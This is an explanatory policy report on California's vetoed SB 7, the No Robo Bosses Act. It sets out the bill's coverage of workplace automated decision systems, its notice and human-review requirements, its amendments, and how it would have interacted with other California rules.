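# California's SB 7, the No Robo Bosses Act: what it would have required of employers

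## What SB 7 was and which employers, workers and software it covered

Senate Bill 7 (SB 7), the No Robo Bosses Act, was a 2025 California bill on employers' use of software that scores or ranks workers or recommends decisions about them. It would have required employers to tell workers about such software, banned some uses of it, and required a human reviewer whenever an employer disciplined or fired someone based mainly on its output. The legislature passed the bill in September 2025, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 13 October 2025. A narrower successor, SB 947, became law on 30 September 2026 and applies from 1 July 2027.

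State Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat who had earlier co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Caucus in Congress, was the author of SB 7. According to LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *CA SB7*, he filed the bill in December 2024 and added its first substantive text on 6 March 2025. The Senate passed it 27–10 on 2 June. The Assembly passed an amended version 45–17 on 11 September, and the Senate accepted the amendments 28–9 the next day. The law would have taken effect on 1 January 2026 if Newsom had signed it, as the law firm Fisher Phillips noted in *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace*. Newsom vetoed the bill, and the Senate sustained the veto on 2 March 2026.

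The text of SB 7 changed a lot between March and September, and many summaries describe drafts that the legislature had already dropped. Even McNerney's announcement of final passage, *CA Legislature OKs McNerney's No Robo Bosses Act*, described a ban on relying "primarily" on software to discipline or terminate workers. The enrolled bill, the final text sent to the governor, only banned relying "solely" on software. This report uses that text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025).

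### The case for the bill and the survey behind it

In California, a bill's "sponsor" is the outside group that promotes it. SB 7's main sponsor was the California Federation of Labor Unions. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 7 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for a July hearing, also lists the California Teamsters Public Affairs Council as a sponsor. The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition. The Senate Rules Committee's *SB 7* (2025), the analysis for the final Senate vote, lists Uber, the trade group TechNet, the California Hospital Association and the state's association of counties among the other opponents.

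McNerney argued that businesses were adopting AI to raise productivity while no safeguards kept machines from harming workers unjustly or illegally. In the March announcement, *McNerney Introduces the 'No Robo Bosses Act' to Ensure Human Oversight*, the senator said the bill would not prohibit the software, but that "AI must remain a tool controlled by humans, not the other way around." McNerney's argument in March covered hiring and promotion as well as firing. By September, the senator was making a narrower promise that workers "cannot be fired or disciplined by robo bosses with no human oversight."

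The Federation cited a 2024 national survey to show that the problem was common. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 7 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for an April hearing, the survey found that 40 percent of workers experience some form of automated task management, and that 63 percent of Black workers, 52 percent of Latino workers and 35 percent of White workers are subject to automated management.

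The survey comes from *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2024). The polling firm YouGov interviewed 1,273 US workers online in July 2024 and asked how regularly, to the best of their knowledge, computer applications automatically assigned their schedules or tasks. For tasks, 32.4 percent answered some or all of the time, and for schedules 33.9 percent did. The 40 percent figure (39.6 before rounding) is the share who reported at least one of the two, so "task management" is a loose label for it. In discussing race, Hertel-Fernandez gives figures for schedules alone: 52 percent of Black workers, 46 percent of Hispanic workers and 30 percent of White workers. These are lower than the Federation's figures for automated management as a whole, but the groups rank in the same order. Hertel-Fernandez attributes the gap to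 the occupations and industries in which people work.

These figures reflect workers' perceptions, and workers may not notice a system or may believe one exists when it doesn't. The tools also "may or may not involve AI," as Tech Policy Press pointed out in *We Need Better Data on Workplace AI*, but this matters little here because SB 7 could cover tools without AI. A more serious limitation is that the 40 percent figure concerns schedules and tasks, while the bill's strictest rules ended up applying to discipline and firing. Hertel-Fernandez found that 31 percent of workers thought their organization used electronic monitoring to discipline people, but an employer can do that without software driving the decision. A survey cited in an October letter to Newsom from EFF (2025), a digital-rights group, and other supporters comes closer to measuring software's role. It found that 60 percent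 of managers used generative AI for decisions affecting employees.

### What counted as an automated decision system

An employer trying to work out whether SB 7 applied would have started with the software. The bill's term was "automated decision system" (ADS), and a program had to meet four conditions to be one:

1. It is a computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or artificial intelligence.
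2. It issues simplified output, such as a score, a classification or a recommendation.
3. That output serves to assist or replace human discretionary decision-making.
4. It materially impacts people.

The first condition is broad because the bill left "data analytics" undefined, and a great deal of ordinary business software analyzes data. The bill did define artificial intelligence, roughly as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. The third and fourth conditions exclude more software. For example, a program that adds up hours for payroll would not be covered, because it replaces arithmetic, which involves no discretion.

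The bill explicitly excluded spam filters, firewalls, antivirus software, identity and access management tools (which control logins and door badges), calculators, databases, datasets and other compilations of data.

McNerney took this definition from existing state law. The Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 7* (2025) explains that a 2024 act, AB 2885, had created uniform definitions for California's AI legislation. The state used the same wording when it required its technology department to inventory the systems state agencies use, but that inventory covers only "high-risk" systems, which are used for decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect. SB 7 used the general definition without limiting it to high-risk systems.

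### Which employers, workers and decisions

SB 7 defined an employer as anyone who, directly or through someone else, employs a worker or controls pay, hours, working conditions or access to work. It set no minimum size. The definition included state agencies, counties, cities, school districts, special districts and labor contractors, which supply workers to other businesses. Early drafts included software vendors, but the Assembly removed them.

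"Worker" covered employees and independent contractors, in private business and in state and local government. Contractors counted if they provided their service "to, or through," the organization. The words "or through" matter for app-based work, where a driver serves passengers through a platform. The Chamber's coalition wanted contractors excluded, arguing that a contract already sets the terms of the job and that customer ratings may be the only performance measure available. But the bill regulated "deactivation" alongside discipline and termination, and deactivation ordinarily means cutting off a contractor's access to the platform through which they get work. Excluding contractors would have left little for that part of the bill to regulate. The Assembly Appropriations Committee, in an estimate the Senate Rules Committee reprinted, put the number of Californians who work for wages or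 salaries at nearly 17 million, not counting contractors.

SB 7's definition of "worker" did not include job applicants. The March draft had included them, and the American Staffing Association objected that agencies would have to send personalized notices to thousands of people a day who had simply not matched a search. McNerney agreed in April to remove applicants from the definition, but they would still have received a short, separate notice.

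The enrolled bill defined an "employment-related decision" as one that materially impacts a worker's pay, benefits, hours, schedule, evaluation, hiring, discipline, promotion, termination, tasks, skill requirements, training opportunities, productivity requirements or health and safety. The July draft did not include the word "materially" and ended its list with a catch-all for any other term or condition of employment. The enrolled bill did not specify how large an effect had to be to count as material.

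### A warehouse, a spreadsheet and a schedule

Suppose a California warehouse operator has 400 workers, most of them its own employees and some from a staffing agency. It licenses software that reads the workers' handheld scanners, compares each person's picking speed with a required rate, and produces a score every shift. Supervisors see the scores, with a flag on anyone who repeatedly falls below the rate, and use them in deciding whom to coach, warn or fire.

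The bill would clearly have covered this software. It analyzes data and produces a score that helps supervisors make a discretionary decision, which can lead to someone losing a job. None of the exclusions applies. The operator and the staffing agency are both employers, all 400 people are workers, and the bill's list of decisions includes evaluation, discipline and productivity requirements.

Suppose a supervisor instead types each picker's daily count into a spreadsheet and reads down the column. The bill would not have covered this, because it excluded compilations of data and calculators. Coverage is less clear if the supervisor adds a formula that weighs speed against errors and labels the bottom tenth "at risk." The label is a classification that assists a discretionary decision, but the bill does not make clear whether the formula is "data analytics" or merely a calculator.

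A similar distinction applies to scheduling software. A program that only displays the shifts a manager has already chosen makes no recommendation. A program that forecasts orders and proposes who should work on Saturday makes a recommendation about hours and schedules, so it would have been an ADS wherever the effect on workers was material. The sponsors appeared to accept this when they told the Assembly privacy committee that employers could go on using an ADS for "less consequential decisions such as setting a worker's schedule." The employer would have had to notify its workers about the program, but would not have needed a person to review each shift.

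If the warehouse's workers had a union contract, SB 7 would not have applied to the parties covered by that contract, so long as it waived the law in clear and unambiguous terms, expressly provided for pay and working conditions, and provided "protection from algorithmic management." The bill did not define that last phrase, so a weak clause might have been enough. It is hard to say how many workplaces could have used this exemption. In a March 2026 survey report, the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2026) described a substantial gap between the workplaces where algorithmic management tools may be most common and those where unions bargain over them, which suggests that many of the workers most heavily managed by these tools would still have been covered by SB 7.

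The federal exemption was narrow. It provided only that SB 7 did not prohibit an employer from complying with regulatory or contractual requirements when supplying the federal government. On a plain reading, a warehouse that ships goods to a federal agency would still have had to follow the bill, except where a federal requirement called for something the bill prohibited.

### Would the bill have covered Ibrahim Diallo?

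The Senate Judiciary Committee illustrated the need for SB 7 with a case the BBC reported in 2018. Ibrahim Diallo was eight months into a three-year contract in Los Angeles when his entry pass stopped working, followed by his logins. A recruiter told him that an email had announced his termination. The next day two people escorted him out, and his manager and director, who wanted him to stay, could not prevent it. It took three weeks to find the cause. Diallo's previous manager, whom the company had laid off, had not renewed the contract in a new computer system, which then marked him as a former employee and sent orders to disable his accounts, each completed order triggering the next. He got the job back but lost three weeks' pay.

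No court or agency ever applied the definition to these facts, so this is only analysis. Diallo would have been a worker, and losing a job is plainly a material effect, but the software fits the definition less well. From the committee's account, it seems to have followed a fixed chain of instructions once a contract lapsed. There is no sign of machine learning or statistics, and only a generous reading of "data analytics" would cover it. It issued no score or recommendation, although one could argue that the word "Inactive" beside Diallo's name was a classification. It is also unclear what discretionary decision the system assisted or replaced, because nobody had decided anything about Diallo. Much of its work was revoking badges and logins, a function of the access-management tools that the bill excluded by name.

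The system probably fell outside SB 7. The best counterargument is that its orders went beyond access control to include an email ending the contract and an instruction to remove Diallo from the building, and that software that ends a contract has replaced a human decision even if nobody meant it to. This argument seems weaker because it addresses only some of the four conditions. The March draft that the committee was analyzing has the same ADS definition as the enrolled bill, so later amendments don't explain why the system would fall outside it.

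The Assembly privacy committee's analysis gives a better example. A company put AI-powered cameras in its delivery vans to evaluate drivers' safety habits. The system wrongly penalized drivers when other cars cut them off, and some lost bonuses as a result. It clearly fits the definition because it evaluated drivers and affected their pay.

### The dispute over "assist"

The Chamber of Commerce thought the definition was far too broad, although it was arguably too narrow for Diallo. The Chamber objected mainly to the word "assists", because a tool that only assisted a person counted as an ADS, and the list of employment-related decisions included even schedules and task allocation. It predicted that workers would get so many notices that they would stop paying attention to them, and it wanted notices only for high-risk decisions such as termination or discipline. It also worried that small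 businesses with no human resources department would come under the law by using simple scheduling software. Local governments added that many counties rely on such systems for the daily scheduling of public safety staff.

The Chamber was right about the scope, as the Saturday schedule shows, but its objections were partly out of date. The list in the final Senate analysis still includes an objection to workers' right to sue, which the Assembly had already removed. By then the word "materially" also gave employers at least some basis for leaving out trivial tools.

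There are still decent reasons to keep "assist". Without it, the warehouse could have escaped the law by having a supervisor click "approve" on every flag, since the software would no longer be replacing anyone. The tools that the Chamber called low-risk also may not be. In Hertel-Fernandez's survey, 47 percent of workers whose tasks were always assigned automatically said they worked faster than was safe or healthy, compared with 15 percent of those whose tasks never were. The injury rates were 10 percent and 5 percent, respectively. The survey cannot show that the software caused the difference, though Hertel-Fernandez reports that the pattern held after adjusting for factors such as industry, occupation and employer size. On cost, the sponsors answered the Chamber that an employer would have to give a single notice when it brought in a system, and further notices only for decisions about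 discipline or termination.

McNerney could have borrowed the Government Code's narrower "high-risk" definition along with the general one. The bill would then probably still have covered the warehouse's picking score when supervisors used it to fire people, but probably not the program that proposed Saturday shifts.

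## Notice to workers and job applicants before a system is used

Because SB 7 kept the general definition, the warehouse operator would have owed its workers a written "pre-use notice" about the Saturday scheduling program as well as the picking score. Section 1522 required an employer to give the notice to each worker the system would foreseeably and directly affect, or to the worker's appointed representative. The March draft had also covered indirect effects, but under the enrolled bill, a truck driver who waits longer when picking slows down would probably not have received a notice about the picking score.

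There were three deadlines:

1. For a new system, at least 30 days before the employer first deployed it.
2. For a system already in use when the law took effect, no later than 1 April 2026.
3. For a new worker, within 30 days of hiring.

If the warehouse first deployed its picking software on 1 June 2026, the notice would have been due by 2 May. If the scheduling program had been running since 2025, its notice would have been due by 1 April 2026. A picker who joined on 15 June would have been owed both notices by 15 July, so the software could have scored that person for a month before the notices arrived. The deadlines also left a gap for systems first deployed soon after the law took effect. A system deployed on 15 January 2026 would have needed notice by 16 December 2025, before the law was in force, and the April deadline would not have applied because the system was not in use on 1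 January.

The California Legislature's July draft set a fourth notice deadline of 30 days after any significant change to the system or to how the employer used it. The enrolled bill dropped that deadline, so the warehouse could have changed how the software weighed speed against errors without telling anyone.

The notice had to be a separate document, written in plain language and in the language the employer routinely used with its workers. A paragraph in the employee handbook would not have been enough, but the employer could have sent the notice by email or as a link. If a warehouse used workers from a staffing agency, the bill did not specify which of the two should notify them, although both were employers.

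### What the notice had to contain

The California Legislature's enrolled text listed seven items for the notice. The right-hand column shows what the warehouse might have written about its picking software. The quota is invented.

| Required content | The warehouse's notice |
|---|---|
| The type of decisions the ADS might affect | "Evaluation, training, discipline and termination." |
| The categories of worker data, their sources and how the employer collects them | "Your handheld scanner records the item, place and time of each scan." |
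| Any key parameters known to disproportionately affect the output | "The time between scans counts most." |
| Who created the ADS | The vendor's name |
| Each quota, the possible penalties for missing it, whether it can change and whether workers get notice of changes | "You must pick 90 items an hour. If you repeatedly pick fewer, we may warn or dismiss you. We may change this number with a week's notice." |
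| The worker's right to access and correct data | See below |
| The ban on retaliation for using that right | "We may not punish you for using this right." |

The quota item would probably have mattered most to the pickers, since it would have told them in writing the quota and the penalty for missing it. In the third item, "disproportionately" could refer to the factors that weigh most in the score or to factors that skew it against some groups of workers. The first reading fits the words better, because the item concerns effects on the output and doesn't mention groups.

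The March draft would have required the notice to include more, such as the system's logic, the types of output it would produce, and who would run it and interpret the results. Under the enrolled bill, a warehouse picker would have learned that the time between scans mattered, but not how the software turned that time into a score or how often the score was wrong.

Employers would also have had to keep an up-to-date list of every ADS in use. The list was not limited to systems used for employment decisions, so on a literal reading a bank would have had to include the software that scores its loan applicants. The July amendments removed a requirement to include the list in the notice, and the enrolled bill gave workers no right to see it. Compiling the list might still have been useful, because organizations don't always know or admit what they use. When California let state agencies report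 their own high-risk systems in 2025, nearly 200 reported none, according to the news outlet CalMatters, although state agencies were using such systems or had used them.

### The right to "access and correct"

The sixth item in the notice was a description of workers' right to "access and correct" data, but SB 7 granted only part of that right. The July draft let workers see the data an ADS used about them and correct errors in it. The September amendments deleted the right to correct and let workers see only the data behind discipline, termination and deactivation decisions. The legislature did not update the notice requirement to reflect these changes.

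An employer following the text literally would have had to tell workers about a right to correct, even though the bill did not give them one. A worker could have argued that the notice provision implied this right, especially since the seventh item banned retaliation for using it. That argument seems weak, because the legislature had deleted the sentence that created the right and left no procedure for using it.

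Larger companies might have avoided this problem by describing in their notices the right to correct personal information under the state's general privacy law, the CCPA. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) implement that law, which lets people, including employees, ask a covered business to correct inaccurate information about them. The CCPA does not cover county governments, so a county could not have described this right in its notice.

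### Why job applicants got less

An employer would have had to tell applicants only that it used an ADS in hiring decisions, and only if it would use one for that position. It could have done so in an automatic reply to the application or in the job posting, and the notice would not have had to include any of the seven items. Applicants whom the software rejected would have had no right to an individual explanation, a human review or an appeal, all of which were in the March draft.

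The American Staffing Association told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that its members could not comply with the March draft. A staffing agency often starts by searching résumés on a job board, in its own candidate pool or across the internet. The search uses an ADS, so the agency has already used the system before it knows whose résumés it will find. To give notice first, the agency would have to notify everyone the search might reach, which the association called "a literal impossibility." The association proposed pop-up notices on agency websites, a line in online applications and notices on job boards. It noted that New York City already accepted website notices.

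The Chamber of Commerce's coalition focused on appeals. Suppose a company with one human resources employee receives 100 résumés for one job. That employee would have to send 100 notices before the decision and 99 after it. Each rejected applicant would then have 30 days to appeal, even though the job had already been filled. To grant an appeal, the company would have to withdraw an offer or dismiss the person it had just hired.

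The April change to the definition of "worker" removed applicants' rights to post-use notices and appeals. McNerney also agreed to let employers notify applicants by automatic reply. The July amendments also let employers give this notice in the job posting, and required it only for positions for which the employer would use an automated decision system (ADS).

The staffing agencies had a good argument about people who never applied, but it doesn't justify everything the amendments removed. An agency can easily notify someone who has sent it an application. The Chamber's example is a good reason not to reopen a filled job, but a weaker reason to let software reject people without human review. The enrolled bill also did little for people who never applied, because the duty to notify began when an employer received an application. Someone passed over in a résumé search would usually have heard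 nothing.

People already on a staffing agency's payroll would still have counted as workers. If the agency used software to choose which of them to send to a warehouse, that would have been a decision about assigning work, entitling them to the full notice.

### What notice would have revealed about Amazon's hiring tool

Both the Senate Judiciary Committee and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited an abandoned Amazon résumé-scoring tool that Reuters reported on in 2018. A team at Amazon began building the tool in 2014. It gave candidates one to five stars, and one person involved said the hope was to feed in 100 résumés, get back the top five and hire those. By 2015 the company realized that the tool was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. Its models had learned from ten years of résumés, mostly from men.

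If Amazon had used this tool to fill a job in California with SB 7 in force, a woman who applied would have learned that the company used an ADS in hiring for that position, but not how many stars she got, what the tool had learned from, or that it treated women differently. Even the full seven-item notice might not have helped, since it covered only parameters "known" to have a disproportionate effect, and Amazon did not know about the problem until its own specialists found it.

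Applicants also could not have learned from a notice whether a tool worked. The Assembly committee described an experiment by the journalist Hilke Schellmann, who answered a hiring tool's prompt by reading aloud an irrelevant Wikipedia entry in German and still got consistently high scores.

Notice has some value, because a rejected applicant who doesn't know that software was involved has no reason to question it. Veena Dubal, a critic of AI that harms workers, told CalMatters that notice is a critical first step for software that sets pay, and hoped that public knowledge would eventually lead to a ban on such software.

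### Too many notices, and facts only the vendor knows

The Chamber complained about the volume of notices, and the sponsors answered that an employer would give one notice per system. The sponsors were broadly right about the enrolled bill. Each picker at the warehouse would have received two notices, one for the score and one for the scheduling program. A hospital with dozens of systems would have had to send many more, and the bill did not make clear whether one document could cover several systems. In his veto message, Newsom sided with the Chamber on this point and criticized the bill's "unfocused notification requirements," Fisher Phillips reported.

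The Chamber also argued that employers might not have the information they would need to disclose. A small business might not know what logic its software used or who created it, and the developer might treat that information as proprietary. The sponsors replied that an employer with the resources to buy an ADS should be able to obtain the information.

Amendments had dealt with much of this objection. The July draft no longer required disclosure of the system's logic, and the final wording, "individuals, vendors, or entities", suggests that the vendor's name would have been enough. The key parameters were still a problem because SB 7 did not require vendors to share them, so an employer would have had to secure them by contract. The notice provisions also had no exception for trade secrets.

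### How SB 7 fitted with California's other rules

Under section 1536, an employer that met SB 7's notice requirements would not have had to follow "substantially similar" notice requirements about employment ADSs in other state laws. But section 1537, which the legislature added in September, made an exception for the privacy agency's rules on automated decisions. Companies subject to the CCPA would still have had to follow those rules, so the employers most likely to face two sets of notices would have benefited least from section 1536.

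The agency's board adopted its rules in July 2025, after weakening an earlier draft under pressure from lawmakers, business groups and Newsom, according to CalMatters. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions, according to the agency's announcement, *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). The rules generally apply only to mid-size and large for-profit employers, as the law firm Littler notes.

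The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules cover decisions about hiring, pay, work assignments, promotion, demotion, suspension and termination, but only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. If warehouse supervisors meet these conditions when they use a system's score to decide whether to warn or fire a picker, the rules require no notice. SB 7 would have required one because the score still assists the supervisor.

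If the supervisors merely approve every flag, the agency's rules do apply, and in several ways they demand more than SB 7 would have:

- The company must explain in plain language, before using the system, how it processes personal information and how the company uses the output. It may withhold trade secrets.
- On request, it must explain how the system produced a particular worker's result and what part that result played in the decision.
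- It must let workers opt out, or let them appeal to a person with the authority to overturn the decision. It need not offer either for hiring, work assignments or pay if it uses the system solely for that purpose and the system works and does not unlawfully discriminate.

Employers that use such technology must also assess its risks. The agency required them to begin complying by 1 January 2026, and they must submit their first summaries by 1 April 2028.

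The agency's rules go further than SB 7 for some applicants. If Amazon's tool had picked five résumés out of 100 and nobody had looked at the rest, the other 95 applicants could have asked how the tool processed their information. Amazon could not have relied on the hiring exception for a tool that unlawfully discriminated. But if a recruiter had properly reviewed every résumé and rating, the agency's rules would not have applied, while SB 7 would still have required its one-line notice.

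The state's Civil Rights Council, which writes regulations under California's antidiscrimination law, took a different approach. Its *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) makes it unlawful to use an ADS that discriminates against applicants or employees on a protected basis, such as race, gender or disability, subject to any available defense. An ADS includes software that only "facilitates" a human decision, such as a program that screens résumés. The rules have applied since 1 October 2025, according to the council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). They cover private employers with at least five employees and public employers of any size.

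The Council's rules do not require employers to test for bias, but a court can consider whether an employer did so, how good the tests were and how it responded to the results. Employers must also keep ADS data for at least four years, including any data used to develop or customize a system for them. In a case like Amazon's, that would preserve both the star ratings and the old résumés behind them. But the rules do not require employers to tell applicants that they use such software, so a rejected applicant might never think to ask for those records.

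## Prohibited uses, and human review before discipline or firing

After giving notice, the warehouse operator would have had to follow section 1524, which limited what an employer could do with the software. The enrolled bill banned five uses of an ADS outright:

1. Violating labor, workplace safety, employment or civil rights law, or preventing compliance with it.
2. Inferring a worker's protected status, such as race, religion, disability or age.
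3. Identifying, profiling, predicting or taking adverse action against a worker for exercising legal rights.
4. Collecting worker data for a purpose that the pre-use notice did not disclose.
5. Making employment-related decisions with customer ratings as the only or primary input.

The ban on violating other laws mostly repeated duties that employers already had. The Senate Rules Committee noted that California already prohibits quotas that leave workers no time for meal breaks, rest breaks or going to the bathroom. If the picking software enforced such a quota, the operator would have broken both that law and SB 7.

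The ban on inferring protected status applied even if the employer did nothing with the inference. The warehouse could not have used its software to guess from a picker's slowing pace that she had a disability. The March draft also banned obtaining such information. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition told the Senate Judiciary Committee that employers could not comply because résumés are full of it, and gave the example of an applicant to the California Democratic Party, who may well list a College Democrats club. McNerney agreed to drop "obtain." The March draft also named immigration status, political beliefs, emotional state and credit history, but the enrolled bill kept only the statuses that California's antidiscrimination law protects.

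The ban on targeting workers for exercising their rights would have mattered most for union organizing. The Assembly privacy committee described a product called Perceptryx, which analyzes surveys and personnel data and flags groups or locations at high risk of unionizing. Using software to predict which workers would join a union would probably have broken this rule. It is less clear whether a risk score for a whole warehouse would have, because the text protected "a worker" and such a score doesn't identify individuals.

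The rule against collecting data for undisclosed purposes did not cover reusing it. If a warehouse collected scan times to evaluate pickers and later used the same records to set their pay, it could have argued that it had collected nothing for the new purpose.

The customer-ratings rule covered every employment-related decision, including schedules and assignments. A ride-hailing platform could not have used software that relied mainly on star ratings to deactivate drivers or send them fewer trips. The Chamber objected that managers are not always present, and that an employee who keeps drawing complaints is likely to face discipline anyway. But the rule restricted only what went into the software, so a manager could still have read the complaints and acted on them.

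### Two bans that the legislature dropped

The July draft also banned "predictive behavior analysis" and most individualized pay-setting. The amendments of 2 September removed both.

The draft defined predictive behavior analysis as using any tool to predict or infer a worker's behavior or characteristics, including beliefs, personality and emotions. The Senate Judiciary Committee warned that this definition probably covered many systems already in use. Read literally, it would have covered a forecast that a picker would miss tomorrow's quota.

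The Chamber argued that financial institutions use predictive software to assess the risk of fraud, and that a ban would expose their customers to fraud. The sponsors called such prediction "pseudo-scientific" and said it relied on potentially discriminatory assumptions, such as those based on where a worker lives. They said Teramind's software, for example, could flag a worker as likely to steal based on debts or spending habits. The Assembly privacy committee cited a study of 47 predictive tools in eight fields, including employment, that found such tools often fall well short of their promised benefits.

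Both sides had a point, because they had different software in mind. Flagging a bank clerk who opens customer accounts without a reason is different from flagging one who has credit card debt. A narrower ban on predicting misconduct from a worker's finances or address would have met the sponsors' concern and still allowed most fraud detection. The legislature instead removed the whole ban, though an early draft of the successor bill restored it, according to the California Legislature's committee analysis, *SB 947*.

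The pay rule would have stopped employers from using data about individual workers to set their pay unless the employer clearly showed either that the differences in pay reflected the cost of doing the tasks or that the data related directly to the tasks the worker was hired to do. In the Assembly's floor analysis, McNerney gave the example of nurses who find shifts through apps such as ShiftKey, where an algorithm had led to different pay for equally qualified nurses. The Chamber called the rule vague and worried that it would prevent employers from rewarding top performers. The exception for task-related data seems to address that worry, since data such as a warehouse worker's picking speed relates directly to the task. The enrolled bill would have required an employer with pay-setting software to give its workers a pre-use notice, but not to justify differences in pay.

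### How far an employer could rely on the software

SB 7 had a separate rule for discipline, termination and deactivation. An employer's duties would have depended on how much it relied on ADS output to make the decision.

| Reliance on ADS output | Allowed? | What the employer owed |
|---|---|---|
| Sole | No | Not applicable |
| Primary | Yes | Human review and a post-use notice |
| Less than primary | Yes | Neither |

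The bill did not define "primarily." Suppose a supervisor dismisses a picker for low scores and two late arrivals, and the scores alone would have led to a warning. It's unclear whether the supervisor relied primarily on the scores. The employer would have judged this first, and it would have had a reason to decide that the supervisor had not, because it would then have owed the picker nothing further.

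Earlier drafts were much stricter. The March draft banned employers from relying primarily on automated decision systems for hiring, promotion, discipline and termination. By July the ban covered discipline, termination and deactivation. Both drafts also required a human reviewer to investigate and compile "corroborating or supporting information" for the decision.

The Chamber's main example was tools that detect and report workers who aren't wearing protective gear. It argued that under the July draft, an employer could never discipline such a worker without confirming the violation through human supervision and an extensive investigation, which would prevent the employer from dealing with hazards promptly. It made a similar point about productivity, since no supervisor can watch everyone all day. The sponsors replied that firing and discipline affect a worker's livelihood enough to justify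 looking at easily accessible information, such as work product, evaluations and peer reviews.

The safety argument was weaker than it sounds, because the draft would have delayed only the discipline. A supervisor could still have told a worker to put on a hard hat, or halted the work until they did. But the Chamber was right that independent corroboration may not exist. If a camera records a worker without a hard hat for ten minutes and nobody else was there, an evaluation or a peer review won't confirm what happened.

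The legislature moved toward the Chamber's position in two steps. On 2 September it narrowed the ban to sole reliance and replaced the investigation with a review of the ADS output and "other information not used by the ADS." On 5 September it deleted the words "not used by the ADS." The deletion makes sense in the hard hat case, because the best evidence is the video that the system analyzed, and watching it would now count toward the review. But it removed a real protection for the picker. A reviewer could now meet the requirement by checking the score against the scan log that produced it, which would reveal an arithmetic error but not a broken scanner.

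In the final Senate analysis, the sponsors still described the bill as requiring "independent, corroborating evidence," although that requirement had been removed. A corroboration rule returned in SB 947.

### What the reviewer had to do

The enrolled bill would have required the reviewer to review the ADS output and to "compile and review other information that is relevant to the decision, if any." It listed examples of such information, none of them mandatory: managers' evaluations, personnel files, the worker's own work product, peer reviews, and witness interviews, which could include relevant online customer reviews.

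The words "if any" are hard to reconcile with the ban on sole reliance. If the reviewer reads a picker's score, looks for other information and finds none, the employer has done the required review, but a dismissal would rest on the score alone. The bill probably allowed that dismissal, since it would be odd to require a search and then forbid every dismissal where the search finds nothing. If so, a dismissal based only on a score could be lawful just because a person had looked for something else. Finding nothing else should be rare for employees, who nearly always have a personnel file, but it could be common for contractors on a platform, where the company may know little about a driver beyond what its software records.

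The bill also set no rule for what happened if the reviewer disagreed with the software. It did not require the reviewer to have the authority to stop a dismissal or to understand how the software produced the score, and the reviewer could be the same supervisor who wanted to fire the picker. A manager could have read a reviewer's note blaming a jammed conveyor and fired the picker anyway. Under the privacy agency's stricter rules, human involvement counts only if the person has that understanding and authority.

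### Do reviewers correct the software?

The value of this duty depends on how often reviewers catch mistakes, and two experiments from 2025 are fairly discouraging.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations. Each time, participants saw two white men, two equally qualified men who were Asian, Black or Hispanic, and one unqualified candidate. They had four minutes to pick three people to interview. The researchers wrote the "AI" recommendations themselves to control the bias. For high-status jobs, participants with no recommendation favored the white candidates 49 percent of the time. They did so 90 percent of the time when the AI recommended only white candidates, and 9 percent when it recommended only the Asian, Black or Hispanic candidates. The recommendations swayed even some participants who rated them as poor.

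These participants were recruited through an online platform and worked quickly on a hiring task with no real consequences. The four main candidates were equally qualified, so following the AI never meant choosing a worse one. A reviewer with a picker's file, by contrast, may have evidence that the flag is wrong.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) used a task with right answers, asking 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions reports. Participants caught 82 percent of errors like swapped digits, but only 31 percent of errors that required understanding the rules for which figures counted. Half the participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one. This group let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures, so its overall accuracy was no worse. A bonus for accuracy made no clear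 difference.

I'd expect many wrong flags at a warehouse to resemble the harder errors.

Even if the scan times are accurate, a picker may be wrongly blamed for a delay that a jammed conveyor caused. A reviewer in a distant office may not know the warehouse floor well enough to spot the mistake.

Experienced people in real workplaces may do better than online recruits. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), a study of warehouse workers, found that managers ask workers for context and do much to resolve discrepancies in the algorithm's records. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, cites several studies in which judges often overrode recommendations, and one in which some judges outperformed the algorithm. But overrides don't always correct mistakes. In one sentencing study in that review, a defendant's race helped predict when judges departed from the algorithm's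 advice. SB 7's review requirement would probably have helped most where managers already asked questions, and its text did little to make other managers ask them.

### What a dismissed worker would have received

An employer that relied primarily on an ADS would have owed the worker a post-use notice at the time it announced the decision. Like the pre-use notice, this had to be a separate document in plain language. It had to contain four things:

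- a person to contact for more information about the decision and for a copy of the worker's data
- the fact that the employer had used an ADS to assist with the decision
- the worker's right to request a copy of the data the ADS used
- the ban on retaliation

The picker would not have learned the score, the reason for the dismissal, or what the reviewer found. A worker who got no notice also could not have known whether that was because the employer had relied on the software only a little or because it had broken the law.

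The worker could ask for a copy of their own data from the past 12 months, but only the data that the ADS had "primarily used" in the decision. The employer had to anonymize information about customers and other workers, and had no deadline for providing the copy. The picker's copy would have included the scan records but might not have included the score, because the ADS produces the score rather than using it.

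The bill would have let workers request their data only once every 12 months. Suppose a picker gets a written warning in March, requests the data, and is fired in October. The March copy contains nothing from the months that led to the firing, and the picker can't request another until the following March. The second copy would still cover the summer before the firing, but five months is a long wait for someone who wants the job back.

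### The appeal and correction rights that disappeared

The July draft would have given this picker an appeal. The process had three main deadlines:

1. The worker had 30 days from receiving the notice to appeal, plus 15 more after requesting the data or the reviewer's evidence.
2. The employer had 14 business days to answer in writing, with reasons.
3. If the appeal succeeded, the employer had 21 business days to put things right.

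The appeal would have had to go to someone who had no part in the original decision and had the authority and resources to overturn it. A fired worker who won would have returned to the same job, pay rate and schedule. If a worker won an appeal of lesser discipline, the employer would have had to stop the discipline and erase it from the worker's record.

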